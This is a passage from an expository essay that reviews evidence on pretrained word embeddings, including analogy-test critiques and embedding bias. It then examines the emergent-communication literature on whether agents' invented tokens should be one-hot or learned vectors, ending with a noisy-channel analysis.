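The first and last columns differ only in the starting vectors, and the gap averages 4.2 points. The random version also has short, trainable vectors, so length and trainability can't explain the gap. The data sets had between about 3,800 and 11,900 sentences, which leaves many words with few or no training examples.

Pretrained vectors help only if they cover the words that matter. *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016) repeats the comparison on four other data sets. On a set of tweets, random vectors scored 89.1 and fixed pretrained ones 83.8. Hashtags and other unusual words often identify a tweet's author, and the fixed vectors for such words were apparently left at their random starting values. A simple classifier based on word counts, with more weight on rare words, did much better. On the other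 three sets, tuned pretrained vectors changed the score by −0.5 to +1.9 points.

Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010), in *Word representations*, had already tested whether this knowledge has to take the form of dense vectors. They took two good existing systems, one that divides sentences into phrases (chunking) and one that finds the names of people, places and organisations. Both were linear models whose features included the words themselves in one-hot form. They added either dense vectors or Brown clusters, and computed both from the same 37 million words of Reuters news.

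The Brown algorithm sorts words into classes according to which words follow which, and arranges the classes in a binary tree. The tagger represents each word as four one-hot vectors, which give its branch of the tree at depths 4, 6, 10 and 20. These vectors are sparse, but they place words that share branches closer together. Two words that share a branch only at depths 4 and 6 are at distance 2, and two words that share none are at distance 2.83.

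The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the true items it finds. The maximum is 100.

| Added features | Chunking | Names, Reuters | Names, a different collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79 | 84.39 | 67.48 |
| Dense vectors, 50 dimensions | 94.10 | 87.93 | 75.74 |
| Brown clusters | 94.11 | 88.52 | 78.84 |
| Both | 94.35 | 89.31 | 80.13 |

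This is some of the best evidence that word vectors help a system to generalise. Dense vectors added 3.5 points on text like the training data and 8.3 on the other collection. The larger gain on the second collection surprised Turian and colleagues, because the unlabelled text included only the first. But Brown clusters did at least as well. They made fewer mistakes on rare names, because the algorithm assigns every word firmly to a class, whereas the dense vector of a rare word gets few updates and stays near its starting value. This result might not hold for later vectors, since Kim's were trained on about 2,700 times as much text.

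The benefit of pretrained vectors also depends on how much labelled data a system has. Qi, Sachan and colleagues (2018), in *When and Why are Pre-trained Word Embeddings Useful for Neural Machine Translation?*, trained translation systems on transcripts of TED talks, with either random vectors or vectors pretrained on Wikipedia. They measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. For Portuguese, Turkish and Russian into English, with between 52,000 and 208,000 training sentences, pretraining added about 3 points. For Galician, with 10,017 sentences, pretrained vectors on the Galician side raised the score from 2.2 to 13.2. Azerbaijani and Belarusian had fewer than 6,000 sentences each, and the score rose only from 1.3 to 2.0 for Azerbaijani and from 1.6 to 2.5 for Belarusian.

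Qi and colleagues then cut the three larger data sets to a half, a quarter and an eighth. The gain was largest when the system with random vectors scored about 3 or 4, so pretrained vectors seem to help most when a system has enough examples to learn the basics of translation but too few to learn the words. Almost all of the benefit came from the language that the system reads. Pretrained vectors on the English side alone changed the scores by between −0.3 and +0.6. Ding and Duh also found that pretrained vectors help most when translated text is scarce, or when there is extra untranslated text on the same subject (*How Do Source-side Monolingual Word Embeddings Impact Neural Machine Translation?*, 2018).

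Qi and colleagues report gains of up to 20 points in the most favourable setting, which appears to be Galician again, where the score rose from 2.2 to 22.4. But 15.3 of those points came from adding Portuguese training data with random vectors, and only 4.9 came from pretraining the two languages' vectors and aligning them, taken together.

Word vectors can be pretrained on existing text, but vectors for symbols that agents invent cannot, because no text in those symbols exists before training starts.

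### Fewer dimensions

Positive PMI rows represent words without the compression. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) built these rows from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Each of the 189,533 words in their vocabulary got a row of 189,533 numbers, most of them 0. The researchers also used singular value decomposition to compress each row to 500 numbers, and trained 500-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on the same text.

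Word2Vec came with many small design choices, such as the extra weight on near neighbours, the removal of frequent words and the power of 3/4 in the noise distribution. Levy and colleagues transferred these to the other methods wherever they could, and tried 672 combinations. One kind of test compares people's ratings of how similar two words are with the cosine similarity of their vectors (the dot product after scaling both to length 1). The other consists of analogy questions. These are the results for a window of two words on each side, with the settings chosen on one half of each test and scored on the other:

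| Method | Numbers per word | Mean correlation, six similarity tests | Google analogies | MSR analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI | 189,533 | 0.61 | 68% | 54% |
| The same, compressed | 500 | 0.63 | 59% | 47% |
| Skip-gram | 500 | 0.63 | 69% | 64% |
| GloVe | 500 | 0.57 | 67% | 59% |

Compression barely changed the scores on the similarity tests and lowered both analogy scores. Skip-gram was clearly ahead only on the MSR questions, which test grammar ("good is to best as smart is to smartest"). Levy and colleagues suspect that skip-gram makes better use of function words such as "the", or of the negative associations that positive PMI discards.

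The settings often mattered more than the method. On a test of how related two words are, the PMI rows' score rose from 0.54 to 0.69 with Word2Vec's default settings. After tuning, the best and worst methods on that test were 0.09 apart. An earlier comparison by Baroni and colleagues put Word2Vec well ahead of counting, but it used Word2Vec's recommended settings and plain settings for the counts.

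Shorter vectors are not inherently better. When Mikolov and colleagues trained continuous bag-of-words on 783 million words, increasing the vectors from 50 to 600 dimensions raised accuracy on analogies from 23.2 to 50.4 per cent. But Turian and colleagues found that 25 dimensions did nearly as well as 200 for recognising names.

Dense vectors have a large practical advantage. Levy and colleagues could not run the counting methods on a text seven times larger because these needed too much memory, while skip-gram took about half a day per setting. Short vectors therefore made it possible to learn from more text, which may be the main way they helped. The similarity tests are only indirect evidence about generalisation, since no system learns a new task in them. Levy and colleagues say only that short vectors "arguably" generalise better.

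### Distances that training can change, and why "good" is next to "bad"

The fixed and tuned results in Kim's table differ only in whether training on the task can change the word vectors. Tuning raised accuracy by 0.6 points on average. Most of that came from the five-grade sentiment task, which gained 2.5 points. On two tasks, tuning lowered accuracy very slightly.

Before tuning, the nearest neighbour of "bad" in the Word2Vec vectors was "good". The two words appear in nearly the same contexts, because almost any sentence about a film, a meal or an idea that contains one would still make sense with the other. Training on contexts therefore gives them similar vectors.

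For a sentiment classifier this is the wrong kind of similarity. Transfer between two words is proportional to their dot product, so a training step on "good" labelled "positive" also raises the score of "bad". After Kim tuned the vectors on film reviews, the nearest neighbours of "bad" were "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid". The fragment "n't" had no pretrained vector and started from a random one, with neighbours that included "os" and "ireland". Training on the task moved it next to "not", "never" and "nothing", so sentiment labels alone can evidently produce sensible distances, at least for a common word.

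Even so, the fixed vectors scored 86.8 on the two-grade task and the tuned ones 87.2. Fixed vectors can do nearly as well because those for "good" and "bad" are close together but not identical. If they were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), weights of (0, 10) would give the words scores of 1 and −1. A network can learn such weights from examples of both words. The closeness causes errors when training includes only one of the two.

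### The analogy test and its critics

Word2Vec owes much of its fame to analogies. The test set of Mikolov and colleagues, usually called the Google set, has 8,869 questions about meaning ("Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to ?") and 10,675 about grammar. A program takes the vector for "Greece", subtracts the vector for "Athens", adds the one for "Oslo" and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only the exact expected word counts as correct. With 640 dimensions and 320 million words of training text, skip-gram got 55 per cent of the questions about meaning right and 59 per cent of those about grammar. A network like Bengio's got 23 and 53 per cent. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) note in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that published scores on the set eventually ranged from about 40 to 75 per cent, with GloVe scoring highest.

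However, the program does not allow any of the three words in the question as an answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them. The nearest word was then the question's third word ("Oslo" in the example) 93 per cent of the time, and its second word another 5 per cent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, made the same change to the standard program, and its accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent.

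Linzen also tried methods that ignored or reversed the analogy. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the third word gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and moving in the opposite direction to the analogy was still right 45 per cent of the time. Over all categories, the full method beat these baselines. But reversing the questions, which should make no difference, lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. For American cities and their states, accuracy fell from 69 to 17 per cent, partly because many cities share a state.

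Rogers and colleagues used a harder set of 98,000 questions, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, on which even the best GloVe vectors had scored under 30 per cent. They found that accuracy falls steadily as the distance between the words in the question and the answer grows. The method works for "follow" and "followed", whose vectors are already close, and much less well for "happy" and "happiness", which play different roles in a sentence. Synonyms and antonyms are particularly hard. Some questions are impossible because the method excludes words that appear in the question. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to ?" is "white".

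All this leaves open whether the vectors lack regular directions or the test measures them badly. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, argue for the second. They worked out when the right answer beats the third word of the question. Take "France is to Paris as China is to ?", scale all vectors to length 1, and write o for Paris − France and o′ for Beijing − China. The program computes China + o. This is closer to "Beijing" than to "China" if

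(China + o) · (Beijing − China) > 0, or China · o′ + o · o′ > 0

Since both vectors have length 1, China · o′ equals China · Beijing − 1, which is −|o′|²/2. The condition is therefore o · o′ > |o′|²/2. If the two differences are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. In the idealised model of Korchinski and colleagues the differences are identical, so the test would succeed with every word allowed. In real Word2Vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the differences usually point in somewhat similar directions, but not nearly similar enough to meet this condition. They also found that the differences are about as long as the word vectors themselves, which contradicts Rogers and colleagues' suggestion that they are too small to move the third word far.

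A weak common direction may still mean something, but only if it depends on matching the right words. Countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the step from any country to any capital points roughly the same way, even from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones. Their score is the chance that the differences for two true pairs are more parallel than those for two shuffled pairs, so 0.5 means no regularity and 1 means perfect separation. Several widely used sets of vectors showed regularity. The parallelograms are real but much less exact than the benchmark scores suggest, and some of the success on the benchmark comes from words of the same class sitting close together.

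### One vector for several meanings

An embedding table has one row for each spelling, so a word with several forms or meanings gets a single vector. Nissim and colleagues give the examples of "read", whose infinitive and past tense are spelled the same, and "Singapore", which names both a country and its capital.

Suppose half the uses of "bank" are about money and half about rivers. "Loan" occurs 8 times as often as chance near the money sense and half as often as chance near the river sense, and the reverse is true of "water". Over all uses, each of them occurs (8 + 0.5)/2 = 4.25 times as often as chance near "bank", a PMI of 2.09 in base 2. If the senses were separate, each word would have a PMI of 3 with one sense and −1 with the other, so the single row fits neither exactly. It also distorts the rest of the space, because the distance between "lender" and "shore" can't be greater than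 the sum of their distances to "bank". If both are close to "bank", they have to be fairly close to each other.

Later layers can partly make up for this. Kim's filters cover several words at a time, so a filter can respond to "river" and "bank" together even though the row for "bank" never changes.

### Social bias

Word vectors pick up stereotypes from text in the same way as other associations. If "nurse" appears near "she" four times as often as chance would predict, the pair's PMI is 2, and skip-gram's training pushes the dot product towards that value. The formula does not distinguish "actress", which is linked to "she" by definition, from "nurse", which is linked to it by custom, so people have to make that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed raters a list of analogies and asked them to mark the stereotypes.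 Their instructions gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype and "king is to man as queen is to woman" as an appropriate analogy.

Nissim and colleagues accept that the bias is real but object to analogies as evidence for it. For "he is to doctor as she is to ?" the usual program returns "nurse", but it could not have returned "doctor" because it excludes the words in the question. When they allowed those words, the answer was "doctor". Similarly, the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". This doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias, because Linzen found that the program nearly always repeats an input word when it can. Vocabulary size also affects the answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered only the 50,000 most frequent words, so "gynecologist", at rank 51,839, could not be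 an answer.

The choice of what to report may be an even bigger problem. Nissim and colleagues describe the first version of a 2019 paper in which Manzini and colleagues accidentally swapped two ethnic groups in their queries. Manzini and colleagues still found examples of the prejudice they were looking for, but further down the lists of answers. Nissim and colleagues recommend methods that find bias without analogies.

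### Embedding tables in 2025 and 2026

When the experiments above were run, programmers often downloaded word vectors and put them into a separate model. Today's language models have returned to Bengio's arrangement on a vastly larger scale. The embedding table starts with random values, and the model learns it along with its other weights while predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The small model Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 800 million weights, judging by its name, and roughly a third of them are in its embedding table.

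Looking up a token's vector in the table is now only the first step. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer mixes the vectors of surrounding tokens into a token's vector, with weights that depend on the tokens. As a simplified example, suppose the row for "bank" is (0.5, 0.5), "loan" is (1, 0) and "river" is (0, 1), and that a layer averages "bank" with one earlier word. After "loan" the vector for "bank" becomes (0.75, 0.25), and after "river" it becomes (0.25, 0.75). The table still has one row for both meanings, but later layers can use a different vector for each context. Nissim and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers had stopped using analogies to evaluate such context-dependent vectors.

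Two 2026 studies, one of months by Karkada and colleagues and one of "is a" relations by Nava and Wyart, suggest that these models keep much of the geometry of Word2Vec. That geometry comes from co-occurrence counts in the training text, and a model can also learn stereotypes from those counts, as Word2Vec did.

Kim's comparison has no direct counterpart in these models. A model's embedding table and the layers above it learn from the same unlabelled text at the same time, so nobody can attribute the benefit of that text to just one of them.

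## The symbols that trained agents invent, and why they are usually one-hot

Emergent communication is the study of signals that artificial agents develop for themselves. Researchers give the agents a task that they can solve only by exchanging signals, and train them until the signals carry information. The agent that sends a message is the speaker, and the one that acts on it is the listener. The message usually consists of tokens, each a symbol from a finite set.

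The basic game comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how words could get their meaning by convention before people had a language in which to agree on one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis analysed a convention in 1969 as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, if everyone else drives on the right, you have reason to do so too, but it would have worked as well if everyone drove on the left.

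In Lewis's signalling game, the speaker sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The listener sees only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get 1 if the listener chooses it and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the start. Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, studied what happens when evolution replaces rational choice. Simple trial-and-error learning can also give the signals meaning.

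### Three objects and three tokens

*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) uses a learning rule that can be played with balls and urns. Suppose the states are an apple, a bell and a cup. The speaker has an urn for each object, containing one ball for each of the tokens 1, 2 and 3. The listener has an urn for each token, containing one ball for each object. In every round, chance picks an object, the speaker draws a ball from that object's urn and sends its number, and the listener draws a ball from the urn with that number. Both players then put their balls back. If the listener's ball shows the right object, each player also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

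| Round | Object | Token sent | Listener's guess | Balls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bell | 2 | bell | a "2" to the speaker's bell urn, a "bell" to the listener's urn 2 |
| 2 | apple | 2 | bell | none |
| 3 | apple | 3 | apple | a "3" to the apple urn, an "apple" to urn 3 |
| 4 | cup | 1 | cup | a "1" to the cup urn, a "cup" to urn 1 |

At the start, the listener is right one time in three. Round 1 raises the chance of success for the bell to 5/12. It slightly lowers the chance for the other two objects, because the listener now leans towards "bell" when it receives a 2. After round 4, the chance is 3/8 for every object. Ninety-nine more successes for each object with the same pairings would raise that chance to 96 per cent. By then the players have a convention in which 3 means apple, 2 means bell and 1 means cup. The rule doesn't make any two tokens more alike than any other two.

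A good convention doesn't always form. In 9.6 per cent of Barrett's runs with three objects, success was still below 80 per cent after a million rounds. These runs approached a state in which two tokens mean the apple and the third means both the bell and the cup. The listener is then right about two times in three, and neither player can do better by changing alone. The failure rate was 22 per cent with four objects and 59 per cent with eight. In a smaller set of runs with three objects, adding a spare fourth token cut the failure rate from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent, but some tokens then meant the same thing.

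*The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports that people playing these games keep a pairing until it has failed several times in a row and then switch. This strategy is more reliable than the urn rule and much faster.

Barrett also noted that every permutation of the tokens occurs. With three objects there are six perfect codes, all equally likely, so two pairs of players who learn separately will have the same code only one time in six. If the speaker from one pair then plays with the listener from the other, the listener is right one time in three, averaged over the six codes, which is no better than guessing.

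### Discrimination, reconstruction and navigation

From 2016 onwards, researchers replaced the urns with neural networks. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications on invented languages and sorted the games into types. The most common is the discrimination game, also called a reference or referential game, in which the listener must pick the speaker's target out of several candidates. In some versions the speaker sees the wrong candidates too. In a reconstruction game, the listener must reproduce the speaker's input from the message alone.

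In a navigation game, one agent knows something about where to go and another has to get there over many steps. Boldt and Mortensen (2022), in *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language*, used the same agent design for all three games. In their navigation game, the speaker sees the listener's position inside a circle and sends one token at each step. The listener has to reach a small region at the centre.

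In their reconstruction game, the listener has to estimate a number between −1 and 1 from a single token. With N tokens, the best code divides the range into N equal intervals, and the listener answers with the midpoint of the interval. The average squared error is then 1/(3N²), or about 0.02 for four tokens and 0.005 for eight. Tokens for neighbouring intervals mean nearly the same thing in this code, but their one-hot vectors are as far apart as those of any other two tokens.

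### Why the messages are discrete

The speaker in these games could send a list of real numbers instead of tokens, and the listener could treat it like any other input. Researchers who forbid this mostly have human language in mind, since words are discrete and hold far less information than a real-valued message can. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) points out that discrete symbols are also easier for people to decode, though it accepts that agents can communicate without them. In other cases, the task itself allows only a narrow channel (the channel is whatever carries the message from speaker to listener).

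Discreteness makes training harder. A neural network learns by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. The speaker computes a score for each token, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and draws one token. A small change in a score usually doesn't change the chosen token, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. At the points where the choice does change, the gradient doesn't exist. The listener can learn in the ordinary way, but the speaker needs some other source of information.

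### Learning from rewards

Policy-gradient learning uses only the reward. The basic version is called REINFORCE. If p is the vector of probabilities and R the reward, each round changes the scores s by

s ← s + R × (one-hot vector of the drawn token − p)

with the step size set to 1. Suppose there are three tokens with equal scores of 0, and the speaker draws token 2. If the listener succeeds and R = 1, the scores become (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33) and the probability of token 2 rises from 0.33 to 0.58. If the listener fails, R = 0 and nothing changes, much as in the urn game.

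Programs usually subtract the average reward from R. With an average of 1/3, a failure counts as −1/3 and lowers the probability of token 2 to 0.26. Barrett tried something similar with the urns by removing a ball after each failure, and the share of successful runs in the game with four objects rose from 78 to 99 per cent.

On average, the REINFORCE update points in the right direction, but any single update depends on which token the speaker happened to draw. This matters little with three possible messages. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), however, the speaker can send up to 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10^56 messages of the full length, and it could try only a tiny fraction of them. REINFORCE also makes no use of the listener's network, which the researchers have access to and from which a program can compute how the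 error depends on the message.

### The Gumbel-softmax estimator and the straight-through trick

The Gumbel-softmax estimator uses the listener by replacing the drawn token with a smooth approximation. For a speaker with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it works as follows.

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each token, say 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3.
2. Turn each into noise with g = −log(−log u), which gives 0.09, 1.50 and −0.19.
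3. Add the noise to the logarithms of the probabilities. The sums are −0.61, 0.30 and −1.80. Token 2 has the largest sum, and picking the largest sum is an exact way of drawing a token with the original probabilities.
4. Instead of picking, divide the sums by a number τ, called the temperature, and apply a softmax. With τ = 1 the result is (0.27, 0.65, 0.08), and with τ = 0.2 it is (0.01, 0.99, 0.00).

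The randomness now comes from u, which does not depend on the speaker's weights, so every step from the scores to the listener's error is smooth and has a usable gradient. As τ falls, the vector approaches the one-hot vector for token 2. During training, however, the listener receives blends of tokens, which can carry extra information. When Havrylov and Titov switched to real tokens at test time, success fell by up to 20 per cent.

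The straight-through trick removes this mismatch. The listener receives the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0) in training as well. When the gradient comes back from the listener, the program treats it as the gradient for (0.27, 0.65, 0.08) and passes it on to the speaker. This gradient is inexact, because the listener never received that vector. Havrylov and Titov estimated the angle between their updates and the true gradient, and after 400 updates it was almost always less than 90 degrees. Small enough steps in such a direction still reduce the error.

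The researchers compared REINFORCE with the straight-through method on a discrimination game with 128 photographs. REINFORCE did better when a message was a single token. The straight-through method did better on longer messages, and REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates. They guessed that for single-token messages, a gradient that is correct on average matters more than one with little noise.

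### From binary digits to strings of tokens

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) tried two formats. In the first, the agent estimates the value of every possible message and usually sends the one with the highest estimate, so each message has its own position in a one-hot vector. They explained that this is hard to learn because a speaker that sends a useful message gets a reward only if the listener already interprets it correctly, and otherwise learns to avoid that message.

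In DIAL, the second format from Foerster and colleagues, a message consists of binary digits. During training, the speaker sends a real number m for each digit. The program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Gradients can pass through these steps from the listener to the speaker. After training, the digit is 1 if m is positive and 0 if not. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential. It flips the sign about 40 per cent of the time when m = 0.5, but only about once in 700 when m = 6, so a speaker that needs reliable messages has to learn extreme values, which survive the rounding. Ten digits can distinguish 1,024 messages, while a one-hot vector would need 1,024 positions to do the same. Binary messages remained in use, and *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*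 (2023) compares several ways of rounding them within DIAL.

The design that others copied most directly came from Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. Their speaker sees two photographs, knows which is the target and sends one token from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener sees the photographs in random order and receives the token as a one-hot vector, which its first layer turns into a dense vector of 50 numbers. It also turns each photograph into a dense vector of 50 numbers, and tends to choose the photograph whose vector has the larger dot product with the token's vector. Both agents learned through REINFORCE, and after 50,000 rounds they succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

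The listener has its own embedding table. Only the messages sent through the channel are one-hot, and the speaker chooses among symbols that are all equally far apart.

Havrylov and Titov extended the design to sequences. Their agents read and write one token at a time, using a 256-dimensional dense vector for each token, and the speaker sees only the target photograph. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), a message describing an object could look like "22 2 0". In 2021, Dessì and colleagues returned to single-token messages, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Their listener, which did not share a visual network with the speaker, picked the right photograph out of 128 in 82 per cent of cases, and in 72 per cent for kinds of object absent from training. One-hot tokens thus allow a good deal of generalisation to new inputs,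 because each token covers a broad class of pictures.

### Continuous vectors and learnable vocabularies

Some researchers did let agents exchange real numbers. Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, compared this with a vocabulary of learnable embeddings. Their navigator has to find coloured cylinders in a given order in a realistic 3D building. An oracle that cannot move has a map showing the cylinders and the navigator, but doesn't know which cylinder comes next. The two send each other messages at every step.

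In the continuous version, a message is a vector of two real numbers. In the other version, the sender sends a probability for each of the K words in a vocabulary. The receiver has its own learned vector w_i for each word and computes the weighted average Σ p_i w_i. If the probabilities were one-hot, this would be the same as looking up a row of an embedding table. The table below gives the percentage of cylinders found, with "path efficiency" lowering the score for detours.

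| Communication | Found, one cylinder | Found, three cylinders | Path efficiency, three cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 26 | 16 |
| Two real numbers | 87 | 63 | 39 |
| Probabilities over two words | 85 | 70 | 50 |
| A single agent with the map | 89 | 70 | 52 |

The vocabulary did better on the longer task, but its messages were continuous, because the probabilities could take any values that add up to 1. When Patel and colleagues tried discrete tokens with the Gumbel-softmax, the agents could not learn the task. The researchers suspected that the complexity of the input and numerical instability were the causes. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of continuous message, not learned vectors with one-hot tokens.

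### What the invented languages lacked by 2021

Agents trained together could solve their tasks, but their languages were of little use outside the pair. Boldt and Mortensen followed the standard practice of testing a speaker with the listener it had trained with. The permutations in the urn game show that many codes can be equally good, and a zero-shot partner, one that did not train with the speaker, has had no chance to learn which of them the speaker uses.

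Many codes were also inefficient. One of Lazaridou and colleagues' speakers, an ordinary network, used only 2 of its 100 tokens, roughly one for living and one for non-living things, and still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. A speaker built to compare the two photographs feature by feature used up to 58. Havrylov and Titov also found several different messages for the same content, and more of them as messages grew longer. Peters and colleagues conclude that agents have no reason to be concise unless sending messages carries a penalty.

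Human readers usually could not make sense of the codes that agents invented. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) reports that most of its agents' languages earned near-perfect rewards but were neither interpretable nor built from reusable parts. Some agents could even play the game on pictures of random noise. The problem of reusable parts remains in Lewis's signaling games, where *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that the standard learners coordinate successfully without retaining what each part of a message contributes.

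### The usual format now

Peters and colleagues searched for publications in June 2024 and classified 165 by channel. Of these, 131 use only discrete messages, 22 only continuous ones and 12 both. Token vocabularies appear in 117 publications and binary codes in 41, with some overlap. Fixed-length messages are more than twice as common as variable-length ones. These categories do not separate one-hot tokens from tokens with learned vectors, so the survey can't show exactly how dominant the one-hot format is. In a typical recent example, Boldt and Mortensen's agents send a single one-hot token and are trained with the Gumbel-softmax.

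Work closer to Lewis has changed even less. In the 2025 model of *Homonyms and context in signalling game with reinforcement learning*, each agent keeps a separate weight for each word-object pair and adds 1 to that weight after a success, as in the urn game.

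## The argument from word embeddings and its analysis of a noisy channel

In 2021 Tucker and colleagues objected to the one-hot format itself. They claimed that it stops agents from acquiring some desirable properties of language, such as zero-shot understanding, and that agents should do what language processing had done. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One-hot tokens are all equally far apart, so the vectors express no relation between one token and another.
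2. Language processing once used one-hot vectors for words, and its models generalised better after dense vectors replaced them.
3. The one-hot tokens of emergent communication resemble those early word vectors.
4. Agents should therefore draw their tokens from a continuous space that they learn, where similar tokens can lie close together.

The tokens would still be discrete, because the speaker would choose from a finite list as before, but each item would be a learned vector of real numbers. Tucker and colleagues also analyzed a noisy channel mathematically, and this analysis supports their conclusion better than the comparison with words does.

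### Listeners already give each token a dense vector

One-hot tokens are equally distant from one another only on the channel, because the listener's first layer turns each token into a dense vector. In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020), that vector has 256 numbers. The listener in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) has a single embedding matrix, which multiplies the message during training and serves as a lookup table afterwards. *EGG* (2019), a software toolkit for building such games, also passes the listener an embedding of the symbol. According to *Speaking Your Language* (2024), agents that follow the EGG pattern are the most commonly used.

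The one-hot agents that Tucker and colleagues trained for comparison also had a first layer. It was 64 units wide, so each token had 64 trainable numbers of its own inside the listener. The speaker has something similar in its last layer, which scores each token by a dot product between the speaker's internal state and a column of weights. Goldberg notes that such columns work as embeddings of the possible outputs.

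A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let the learned tokens be the rows of a matrix T, and let d be the one-hot vector that marks the speaker's choice, so that the token on the channel is dT. The listener's first layer has weights W and computes

(dT)W = d(TW)

A listener that received d, and whose first-layer weights were TW, would compute the same numbers. So if the channel has no noise and at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, a team with one-hot tokens can do everything that a team with learned tokens can. Training adjusts different weights in the two teams, so it might still lead one of them to a better solution, but the equal distances between one-hot vectors are not a reason to expect this.

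### What learned tokens can still change

The algebra no longer holds if the channel adds noise. The listener's first layer receives the token only after the noise is added, and no later processing can recover the information lost. A listener that receives one-hot tokens can learn to treat two of them alike, but it cannot move them further apart on the channel, whereas learned tokens can spread out there.

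Learned tokens also help with vectors that nobody sent in training. Suppose there are ten tokens, one for each of ten kinds of picture, and training leaves out cats. If the listener receives one-hot vectors, its row of weights for "cat" gets no useful training, just as the row for "dog" stayed random in a text without dogs. If the tokens are points in three dimensions, the listener has only three rows of weights, and every token trains all of them. A new point near "dog" then gets a response like the one for "dog". But the new point still has to be placed near "dog", and the agents can't do this for a kind of picture they have never seen.

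A one-hot listener can also process vectors that are not one-hot. If it receives (0.5, 0.5, 0), its first layer computes the average of two rows of its weight matrix. Tucker and colleagues did not try such blends on their one-hot agents because the format forbids them, but that rule only restricts what the speaker may send.

A channel with c dimensions can carry only c different one-hot tokens, but any number of learned ones. The binary messages of Foerster and colleagues also get around this limit, with 2^c tokens in c dimensions. A sequence of one-hot tokens allows more messages too, but takes longer to send. In either case, the extra tokens are vulnerable to noise. For example, the eight corners of a cube make eight tokens in three dimensions, but with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each dimension, the listener identifies them correctly only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 87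 per cent for three one-hot tokens.

### How far the comparison with words holds

The second premise, that dense vectors improved language processing, is true, but most of the measured gain came from pretraining on large bodies of text. Agents that invent symbols have no such text, so they lack the main cause of the improvement.

The history also differs from the third premise. The one-hot models that dense vectors replaced were mostly linear, such as logistic regression. Neural networks for language used dense vectors early on, starting with Bengio's in 2003. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), words enter the network as index numbers, and its first layer maps each one to a vector that training adjusts for the task. The agents of the 2010s are neural networks of this kind, so they had already made the change that Tucker and colleagues wanted.

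A language program also has no counterpart to the noisy channel. A word reaches the network without noise, and its dense vector never leaves the program. In the agents' setting, the closest counterpart to that vector is the listener's own row of weights for a symbol. Sending dense vectors over the channel is a different proposal and needs its own justification.

There is some evidence that one-hot vectors can harm agents in other places. *Speaking Your Language* reports that agents memorised the data when they received observations as one-hot vectors, so its agents receive plain numbers instead. A network that receives 7 and 8 as numbers starts with the information that they are close, whereas a network that receives them as one-hot vectors has to learn it. With plain numbers, the useful distances come from the designer's choice of input, not from anything the agents discovered.

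A later paper, *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023), repeats the claim that one-hot tokens are equally far apart and adds that each contains the same amount of information. The second claim is wrong if "information" has its usual technical meaning. A token that the speaker sends with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, whatever its vector. A token for half of all cases therefore carries 1 bit, and a token for one case in 500 carries about 9.

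### A game with a noisy channel

The analysis by Tucker and colleagues reduces communication to one token and one guess. There are z tokens, which are the rows T₁ to T_z of the matrix T, and the channel has c dimensions. A round goes like this:

1. The speaker sends token i with probability P(i).
2. The channel adds random noise to each of the c numbers, and the listener receives m = T_i + noise.
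3. The listener guesses that the token was j, and both agents earn the reward R[i, j].

Every number in a token must lie between 0 and 1, so all the tokens lie inside a cube with sides of length 1 (a hypercube if c is more than 3). Without a limit like this, the problem would be trivial, because the agents could move the tokens arbitrarily far apart and ignore the noise.

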